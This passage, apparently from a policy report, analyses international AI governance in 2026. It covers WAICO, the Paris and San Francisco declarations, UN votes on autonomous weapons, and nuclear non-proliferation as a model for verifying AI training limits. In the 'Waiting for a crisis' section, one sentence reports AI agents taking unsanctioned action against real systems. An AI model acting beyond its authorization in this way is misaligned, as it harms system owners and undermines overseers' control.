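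The UN's Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July. Every UN member can take part, which makes it the most inclusive of these forums. But governments designed it for discussion and gave it no power to adopt rules. Costa Rica's proposal for compatible incident reports would turn the talks into the first level of coordination if enough states adopted it.

On 16 July, 29 states signed the agreement creating WAICO in Shanghai. China had proposed the body a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa were among the founders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and his presence gave the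 new body some of the UN's legitimacy. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN. The agreement's stated aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but testing and incident reports are not among the priorities. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. China accounts for roughly two-fifths of those people, so the other members make up a smaller share of the rest of the world's population.

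### September to November 2026

India hosted the BRICS summit in September. BRICS also includes China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the Emirates. India and the Emirates had stayed out of WAICO, but they still had BRICS as a regular forum for dealing with China.

On 9 November, governments and companies meeting in Paris signed the most detailed safety text of the year. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. (Early press reports of the "Paris Call" counted six states and ten companies.)

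The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which should cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to strengthen channels for reporting serious incidents. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

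This is much closer to safety coordination than anything signed in New Delhi or Shanghai, but the text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Anthropic and OpenAI can supply some of the knowledge that the US government would otherwise have to provide, but the June order to cut off foreigners showed that the government might not let them share it.

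None of the eight countries in the table signed. Sierra Leone, which is far poorer than any of them, did sign, and so did Bahrain. Poverty and Gulf ties to Washington therefore do not explain well why the eight are absent. The published text does not show whom France invited.

On the same day, China's foreign ministry welcomed the Chinese legislature's approval of the WAICO agreement. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that China was the first member to ratify and that the number of founders had reached 38. The ministry's spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

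Six days later, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica retreat. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists India, the Emirates and Qatar among the signatories, along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They want to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer, and ports, power supplies and communications from disruption or hostile control. Five working groups are to turn these aims into practical cooperation, but the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

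One working group will deal with AI security and resilience. Its work could help a later safety agreement, since limits on training achieve little if anyone can steal a finished model's weights. Another will deal with "pro-innovation" policy, which could work against such limits. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain.

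Two leaders then called for something broader. On 23 November, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. WAICO took about a year to go from proposal to signature, even though it has no power over the AI models its members train. A framework with independent oversight would have to settle much harder questions in the same time.

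On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham plans to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa are members of the G20, as are the United States and China. Nigeria and Kenya are represented through the African Union, but the United Arab Emirates is not a member. The G20 suits the purpose better than the Paris meeting did, but it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could insist on removing the compact's substance.

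### Is AI diplomacy splitting into blocs?

Several analysts fear that rival groupings will fragment AI governance. If they are right, states that join one group should stay out of the other, the groups' texts should set diverging aims for their members, and the rivalry should make it harder to agree on shared safety rules.

A state can formally join both WAICO and Pax Silica, as Kazakhstan has done. Georgia has signed both WAICO and the Council of Europe convention, which the United States and Britain also signed. WAICO claims to be open to any state.

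Kazakhstan is the only country on both The National's list of 20 countries in Pax Silica and SESEC's list of 37 in WAICO. Two lists of that length drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would share about four countries. None of the 37 WAICO countries signed either the Paris or the San Francisco declaration in November. Region and income explain much of this pattern, and old alliances explain some of the rest. Still, none of the eight countries in the table appears in both groups, which is consistent with the early stages of a slow sorting into blocs.

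Where safety is the main subject, countries divide less clearly into groups. Kenya belongs to WAICO but also works with American and British testers. Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. All eight countries have access to the same UN panel.

The texts do not yet conflict, mainly because they require so little of the states that join. WAICO's priorities include technology cooperation and joint work on open-source AI, while the San Francisco signatories want to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors. A state in both groups could accept both aims today, but it would have trouble if a Pax Silica working group later asked it to withhold something already promised under a WAICO project.

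Open-weight models are the most likely source of conflict over safety. The Paris Declaration acknowledges the risk that users will strip safeguards from downloaded models, but it also aims to preserve the benefits of open development. If its signatories restricted releases, WAICO members whose national models depend on published weights would have reason to object, and China could offer them an alternative.

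Fragmentation also causes problems even without conflict. An African or South-East Asian ministry with only a few AI specialists cannot follow the UN Dialogue, WAICO's council, a summit series and several working groups at once. It will probably concentrate on the bodies that offer training or equipment, none of which is mainly about frontier safety.

### Did anyone broker or weaken a safety clause?

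India's summit in New Delhi in February was the first since Bletchley to win the support of both the United States and China. Both countries signed at Bletchley in 2023. The United States signed the Seoul ministerial statement, but China did not. China signed the Paris summit statement of 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

The New Delhi text is evidence that a non-aligned host can get the United States and China to agree to the same text, but it doesn't show that India could do so for a demanding one. The content had become weaker since the earlier summits. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm, and ministers in Seoul discussed thresholds for severe risk. In New Delhi, secure and trusted AI was one of seven themes.

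France, an American ally, moved the AI summits away from safety when it hosted in 2025, so it would be unfair to blame non-aligned states for the change. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it found the text too weak on national security and global governance. The Trump administration objected to regulation in general. India inherited a summit series that had already turned towards investment and access, and had its own reasons to keep it there.

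Little public evidence shows who proposed or removed particular clauses, so nobody can say with confidence that India, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates weakened a safety commitment. There is also no documented case of one of them saving such a commitment from a dispute between the superpowers. At most, the record shows that India assembled a wide coalition for a text with modest safety content.

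The positions of China and the United States matter more here than any middle-income country's choice. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If both judgements are correct, binding limits would be unachievable even if all the states in the table joined the same organisation.

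### Who writes the rules

Some governments may sign fewer declarations because they had no part in drafting them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle in which African, Asian, Latin American, Caribbean and Pacific countries with little computing power and few specialists depend on foreign technology, have little influence over the rules for it, and then have to adapt to rules designed for other societies.

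Okolo and Raji want these countries to help originate agreements, and object to bringing them in at the margins of a meeting or asking them to sign a finished text. This would mean rotating leadership, regional working groups with power to decide, training for officials, and money for travel and local research. Travel funding matters because a ministry that cannot send the same expert to three successive meetings will struggle to change a draft.

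The Council of Europe convention is Okolo and Raji's most telling case, though the evidence from it is mixed. It was the first binding international treaty on AI and is open to non-European states. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, none of them from the countries they study. Yet Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it. Taking part was evidently not enough to produce early signatures. Legislatures are slow, and governments that helped with the wording may still see a treaty drafted under a European organisation as European.

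Regional agreements attract more support. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and a proposed $60 billion fund after a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. This fits their argument that states back rules they helped to write. It also fits the simpler explanation that governments readily endorse a text that offers money and imposes no limits. An African-led text with burdensome commitments, such as incident reports or inspections, would test which explanation is right.

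Okolo and Raji saw a "glaring absence" of leadership from middle-income countries in the main AI initiatives, but noted that India was about to host the next summit. India has since hosted it, and used the position mainly to promote access to AI. Wider participation is likely to change which subjects an agreement covers, and that may not help those who want strict limits on frontier models.

### Waiting for a crisis

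Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can solve the problem, which they attribute to the interests of the main players, including the two superpowers. They find middle powers too worried about losing access to frontier technology to press for strict rules. International bodies cannot enforce anything, and those that work by consensus tend to settle for what the least willing member accepts. Companies also far outspend regulators. Industry forecasts put the largest cloud firms' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, compared with about €1 billion set aside for carrying out the EU's AI Act.

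They conclude that fast progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse, misuse of autonomous weapons or loss of control over a system. A visible disaster gives leaders more to lose by doing nothing, shortens the time for decisions, and makes it harder for companies and reluctant ministries to block action. Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had held up, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks.

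Disasters do not reliably have this effect, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge. COVID-19 was a far larger shock than Chernobyl, but the international response was disjointed. They say the effect depends on four conditions. Leaders must see the event as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure. Someone must hold authority that others accept as legitimate. Channels for coordination must already exist, and the main actors' incentives must align long enough for them to reach an agreement.

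The theory is hard to test because when an incident leads to nothing, anyone can say it was too small to count. In 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems, and governments responded with declarations. That is consistent with the theory, but it is equally consistent with the possibility that no likely incident would be enough. The successful cases also come from fields where governments had already built institutions and agreed on most of the facts.

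The argument matters in practice to non-aligned states even if it is not fully right, because whoever had testers, draft treaties and working telephone lines would probably make the decisions after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries without these will have rules imposed on them. They recommend preparing treaty texts with agreed red lines in advance and giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, which India's institute lacks.

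Legitimacy could be a problem for the superpowers too. If the United States and China produced an emergency treaty within weeks, they would need India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies to apply it on their own territory almost at once. Those governments would find the treaty easier to defend at home if they had helped to prepare the text. On this view, the weak forums of 2026 are worth joining for the contacts and drafts they produce, even if no one keeps the promises made in them.

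### What a signature predicts

A government's signature is informative when governments that don't mean to comply have a reason not to sign. Suppose that half of all governments would keep a safety promise once it became burdensome, and half would not. If signing demands almost nothing of them, perhaps 95% of the first group and 80% of the second will sign. A government that has signed then has a 54% chance of belonging to the first group (0.95 / 1.75), barely above the original 50%. If joining means admitting inspectors, perhaps 70% of the first group and 10% of the second will join, and the chance rises to 88% (0.70 / 0.80). These percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

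Most of the texts in the table fail this test. They contain so few duties that a state could hardly break them, so perfect compliance would be no evidence of how that state would treat a limit on AI training.

A country that signs the WAICO agreement must still ratify it before it takes effect there. When China ratified in November, none of the other founders had done so. Brazil's government still needs the approval of Congress, so it is premature to count Brazil as a full member of the Chinese-led body, as many summaries of the July ceremony do.

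Governments change their minds or hold two positions at once, so one signature or vote does not reliably predict the next. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and refused to sign the Paris summit statement five months later. In February 2026 it voted against the UN's scientific panel and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration within the same two weeks. There is no reason to expect India or Saudi Arabia to be easier to predict in this way.

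A government's domestic policy is a better guide to its commitment to AI safety than the declarations it signs. India and Nigeria both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but India has since budgeted little for safety and Nigeria's main AI bill leaves out incident reporting.

The promises made in November 2026 will be easier to check than most. The Paris signatories said they would publish evaluation results in a common format, so outsiders can see whether they do. The San Francisco working groups will have to decide which technologies members should protect and from whom. India and the Emirates may then have to choose between keeping a commitment to Washington and buying from or selling to China.

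## Votes on military AI

Recorded votes in the UN General Assembly are easier to interpret than signatures on AI declarations because every member can take part, and those that do must publicly vote yes, vote no or abstain. The Assembly's resolutions on military AI are not binding, so a government gives up little by voting yes. A no vote or an abstention is more informative because it attracts criticism and a government usually has a reason for it.

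### The resolutions on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. The General Assembly has voted on such weapons every year since 2023. In the first resolution it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in the second it arranged informal consultations in New York. In 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish a set of elements for an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". The CCW restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs.

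Each resolution goes to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full General Assembly. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

Attendance explains much of the change in vote totals. In 2023, for example, 26 states did not vote in the full Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2026 figure, which is seven higher than the committee's total a year earlier (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Support has therefore held up even though the United States now opposes the resolution.

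The next table shows how eight non-aligned or middle powers voted in the full Assembly. The 2023 column comes from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). For 2024 and 2025, the published lists include only opponents and abstainers, so a state on neither list voted yes or was absent.

| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | AI in the military domain, 2025 |
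|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| UAE | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
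| Nigeria | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |

India moved furthest. It was one of four countries that voted no in 2023, but it neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. The United States voted yes in 2023 but joined Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea in voting no in 2025.

### Military AI beyond weapons

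A separate resolution covers military uses of AI in general, including intelligence and planning. The Assembly first passed it in 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. In 2025 the vote was 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. Türkiye, which abstains in votes on autonomous weapons, neither opposed this resolution nor abstained, perhaps because the text does not point towards a treaty.

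The 2025 Assembly also demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI, in a resolution that passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Britain, Russia and the United States voted against it, but none of the eight states in the table did. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* recorded a similar split in the First Committee. Support for resolutions on military AI fell by about fifty votes when the text covered nuclear weapons.

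Governments have also made voluntary promises. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, about sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Sixty-one endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul the following year, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. India endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text.

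The United States sponsored a political declaration on the military use of AI in 2023. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, mostly American allies and partners. Türkiye had endorsed it, but India, Brazil and Pakistan had not. The declaration asks armed forces to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. Each government decides for itself whether its forces have complied.

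### India's objections and Brazil's case

Indian diplomats have objected mainly to the forum and the timing. When India voted against the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, it argued that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the right forum because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns and includes the main military powers. India said a parallel process in the General Assembly would duplicate the CCW's work. It has also called a binding treaty premature while governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and maintains that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons.

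Brazil wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. Like India, it has worked through the CCW, but it thinks the preparatory work there is enough to start negotiating. Brazil made this case on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 and 47 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In their joint statement, the countries acknowledged that the draft "remains a work in progress" but called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. This is a reasonable answer to India's point about definitions, since negotiators usually settle definitions while they write a treaty.

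Regional groups have gone further than the UN resolutions. In the Belén communiqué, agreed in Costa Rica in February 2023, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. West African states, including Nigeria, backed a binding treaty at a meeting in Freetown in April 2024. The African parties to the CCW took the same position as a group in March 2026. By September, Automated Decision Research counted 130 states that had expressed support for a binding instrument.

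### Geneva after the 2026 deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In early September the CCW's expert group agreed on a text, and the Dutch foreign minister announced it as a consensus of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. By then a majority of the convention's parties, 70 in all, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft.

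The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand proposed opening negotiations. Guterres asked the delegates for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

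The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether the accord would be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil had helped assemble a large coalition from several continents, the kind supporters of middle-power diplomacy hope for, but the coalition had no way to outvote or pay off the states that refused.

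According to Reuters, some observers want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments produced the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions this way, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and perhaps discourage other states from using the weapons. A treaty of this kind would work less well for frontier AI models, because the states most likely to stay out have nearly all the developers.

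### Do stronger military powers resist more?

Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that five of the fifteen states that opposed or abstained in 2023 (China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye) were investing heavily in military AI. But some supporters also invest heavily, so this does not show whether investment affected how states voted.

A fairer test compares the largest military spenders with all other countries. The table shows how many of the fifteen largest spenders in 2024, as ranked by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, voted against the autonomous weapons resolution or abstained in the full Assembly. The list of countries that did so in 2024 comes from Human Rights Watch (2024).

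| Year | Of the 15 largest spenders | Of the other 178 UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 (33%) | 10 (6%) |
| 2024 | 7 (47%) | 11 (6%) |
| 2025 | 6 (40%) | 7 (4%) |

Large spenders were therefore six to ten times as likely to resist. The real difference is probably larger, because a government can support the resolution and still oppose a treaty. Britain, for example, voted yes in 2023 but considers existing law sufficient.

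Automated Decision Research's data on the Geneva talks show a similar but weaker pattern. Half of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March 2026 supported a binding instrument, compared with about 70% of all other states. Speaking often is only a rough sign of military interests, since this group includes Austria and Panama as well as Russia and the United States.

Among the eight states in the earlier table, military spending predicts votes better than troop numbers do. India and Saudi Arabia spend far more than the others, and both resisted in the 2023 and 2024 votes. Pakistan has many more troops than Saudi Arabia or Türkiye but has called for a ban since 2013. Having an arms industry is a weaker predictor. Türkiye is a leading exporter of armed drones and abstains every year, but Brazil exports military aircraft and leads the campaign for a treaty. The United Arab Emirates stopped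 abstaining after 2023 while its state-owned arms group continued to develop drones.

### Threats, allies and forums

Regional threats explain some votes that spending does not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the other five border Russia or Ukraine. All except Romania announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty. But of the six, only Poland still abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025, when the danger from Russia had hardly receded, so the wording of the resolution must have mattered too.

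India also votes with its neighbours in mind. In November 2026, India and Israel were the only states to oppose a resolution on regional arms control, which Pakistan and Belarus had proposed and 180 states supported. *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that India cited cross-border security. Pakistan faces the same rivalry but wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. One plausible explanation is that a state under threat may resist limits on weapons in which it expects to lead and welcome them where it expects its rival to lead.

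Alliance ties explain little about how the eight voted. None of them voted no when the United States switched from yes to no, whereas Israel went from an abstention in 2024 to a no in 2025. Saudi Arabia abstained before and after the American switch, and Türkiye abstained in 2023, when nearly all its NATO allies voted yes.

India's record fits a preference for the CCW better than the other explanations. India opposed the resolution that started a UN process outside the convention, abstained when the Assembly arranged consultations in New York, and stopped resisting when the Assembly told the CCW to finish its own work. Its armed forces and its rivalry with Pakistan changed little over those two years, so they explain the shift less well. But preferring the CCW can also be a way to resist, because the CCW works by consensus. India can block an outcome it dislikes there, and it can usually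 let Russia or the United States take the blame.

### What the votes imply for frontier models

Governments divide differently over civilian AI than over military AI. On 25 November 2026, another General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). Of the EU's members, only Poland had opposed or abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025. The large majority on weapons would therefore not automatically carry over to an agreement on AI models, even among governments that generally favour rules.

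The motive behind the weapons votes is more likely to carry over to limits on AI training. States seem more willing to accept limits on things they neither have nor expect to have soon. Of the six countries compared earlier, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and India could most easily breach a training limit, and all three resisted the 2023 resolution. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which are further from being able to breach one, voted for it. Six countries are too few to prove a pattern, and by 2025 only Saudi Arabia was still abstaining. Still, Brazil's support for a weapons treaty is weak evidence that it would accept a training limit once it has the supercomputers it is now buying.

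India's argument about definitions would apply at least as easily to frontier models, which also lack an agreed definition. Negotiators could avoid part of this objection by using a numerical compute threshold. They should also expect India to prefer a forum where it has a veto, and such a forum could fail as the Geneva conference did.

These votes do not show whether a state would admit inspectors. The proposed rules on autonomous weapons mostly concern how armed forces design and use them, whereas a limit on AI training would require giving inspectors access to data centres, many of them privately owned. A government could sincerely favour the weapons rules and still refuse that access.

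The votes would be most useful for predicting how governments would respond to a limit on AI training that also covered armed forces. Military and civilian developers use the same chips, and a general-purpose model can help plan an attack as well as write software. States could therefore evade a limit that exempted military projects by moving forbidden training runs into their defence ministries. But governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons would have the same reasons to resist a training limit that included military projects.

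## The nuclear record

Votes on military AI are not binding, but nearly every non-aligned state has accepted a binding limit on nuclear weapons and inspections to verify compliance, some for more than fifty years. The nuclear record shows what these states wanted in return and what happened to those that refused.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one and opens its nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body. In return, members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

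The restraint has mostly held. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts nine nuclear-armed states and perhaps 40 more that could build a weapon if they chose. The treaty has therefore survived even though many states could build a weapon. But it could also survive a few failures, and its remaining members stayed after India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, an agreement to prevent it could not survive even one such failure.

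### Plutonium, chips and model weights

Nuclear inspections are possible because a bomb needs material that is scarce and hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for a weapon. Governments declare what they hold, and inspectors check the totals by measuring it. Iraq exposed a weakness in this method by running a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared.

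In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. A country could import the most advanced chips only if it complied with the safeguards of an international AI agency. Withholding chips could hurt a country more than withholding nuclear equipment, because fewer companies make chips. By Belfield's count, each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

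Chips are comparable to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but a finished model has no nuclear counterpart. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can notice when a state gives away a kilogram of plutonium because its stock shrinks, whereas a state that copies a model's weights still has the original. Inspectors could therefore police the training of new models but not reliably track copies of existing ones.

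The IAEA has also used the same threshold quantities of plutonium and uranium for decades, whereas a given set of chips can train better models as methods improve. Belfield assumed that the computing power needed for frontier training would keep growing sharply, perhaps to 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Belfield acknowledged that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests the concern is real.

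### India's 34-year wait

India refused to sign the NPT because it divided states permanently into those that could keep nuclear weapons and those that could not. India also had a security reason, since China had tested a weapon in 1964. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), notes that Japan, Taiwan and Australia also began moving towards nuclear weapons after that test. American efforts helped stop those three, but not India. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

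The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for exports. The United States also made sanctions against proliferating states automatic. In 1992 the group began requiring most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, which India would not do. By the mid-2000s a shortage of uranium was forcing Indian reactors to run well below capacity.

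India carried out another series of nuclear tests in 1998. The United States wanted India as a partner to balance China, and under heavy American pressure the suppliers exempted it from the 1992 rule in September 2008. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and to maintain its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and still did not join the NPT.

India got much of the access to nuclear technology that the treaty offers while accepting only some of its restrictions. Barrett's model predicts this kind of reward for a hold-out, though India waited 34 years for it and produced less electricity in the meantime than it could have. The waiver did bring inspectors into reactors that India might otherwise have kept off-limits. But countries that had renounced weapons to get the same technology had reason to think they had given up too much. The suppliers kept up their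 restrictions only until the strongest of them wanted something else from India, and plans to punish AI hold-outs by withholding chips could fail in the same way.

Governments in an AI agreement might also get no warning like the one nuclear suppliers received in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device and announced it. Foreign instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, but a forbidden training run would show up at most as heavy electricity use, so other governments might learn of it only when someone used the model.

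### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In the 1970s Brazil and Argentina were rivals with military governments, and both were developing nuclear technology that could have led to weapons. Neither had joined the NPT, which both considered discriminatory. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to Argentina's enrichment plant and showed it to him in 1987. Sarney showed Alfonsín a Brazilian enrichment plant the following year.

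In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear facilities. They also agreed to IAEA safeguards that year. Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998, seven years after it agreed to Argentine inspections.

Argentina and Brazil's inspections of each other's nuclear facilities are the best precedent for middle-income countries verifying one another's promises without a superpower in charge. The conditions were unusually favourable, because neither country faced an enemy that a bomb would have deterred and both needed foreign credit and technology. Pairs of states with similar AI capability could try something similar, starting with visits to each other's data centres. This would reassure the two states about each other, but would do little to reassure the United States or China unless a wider body also took part, as the IAEA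 did in South America.

Brazil still declines the Additional Protocol. Brazilian officials argue that the country already admits two sets of inspectors, and that the nuclear-weapon states should disarm before asking others for more. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its project to build a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant so that IAEA inspectors could not see how the machines worked. Under a compromise, inspectors could see the pipes and valves and account for the uranium, but not examine the centrifuges.

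A similar compromise could partly answer China's objection that AI inspections would expose its model weights. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without seeing what the chips were computing. But this would be a weaker check than the one at Resende. Inspectors can tell from a uranium sample how far it has been enriched, but they may not be able to tell from electricity records whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or serving customers. Brazil's refusal of the protocol also suggests that a state can keep its main promise for decades and still resist deeper inspection, especially if it thinks the other side has not kept its promises.

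### South Africa, Indonesia and the 1995 extension

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its apartheid government completed six in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, and IAEA inspectors used production records to check that the uranium was accounted for. When the government decided to disarm, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and it was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. These changes explain the decision better than foreign inducements do.

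A state could promise to give up a dangerous AI model, as South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, but nobody could check the promise as thoroughly. South Africa had a known amount of uranium, so inspectors could check whether any was missing. Deleting a model leaves no comparable evidence that every copy is gone.

South Africa had unusual authority when NPT members met in 1995 to decide the treaty's future, because it had given up its nuclear weapons. The treaty's original term was 25 years, and the United States and its allies wanted to extend it indefinitely. Indonesia then chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries. Together with Nigeria, Iran and several others, Indonesia proposed renewable 25-year periods, which would have given members regular chances to demand progress on disarmament.

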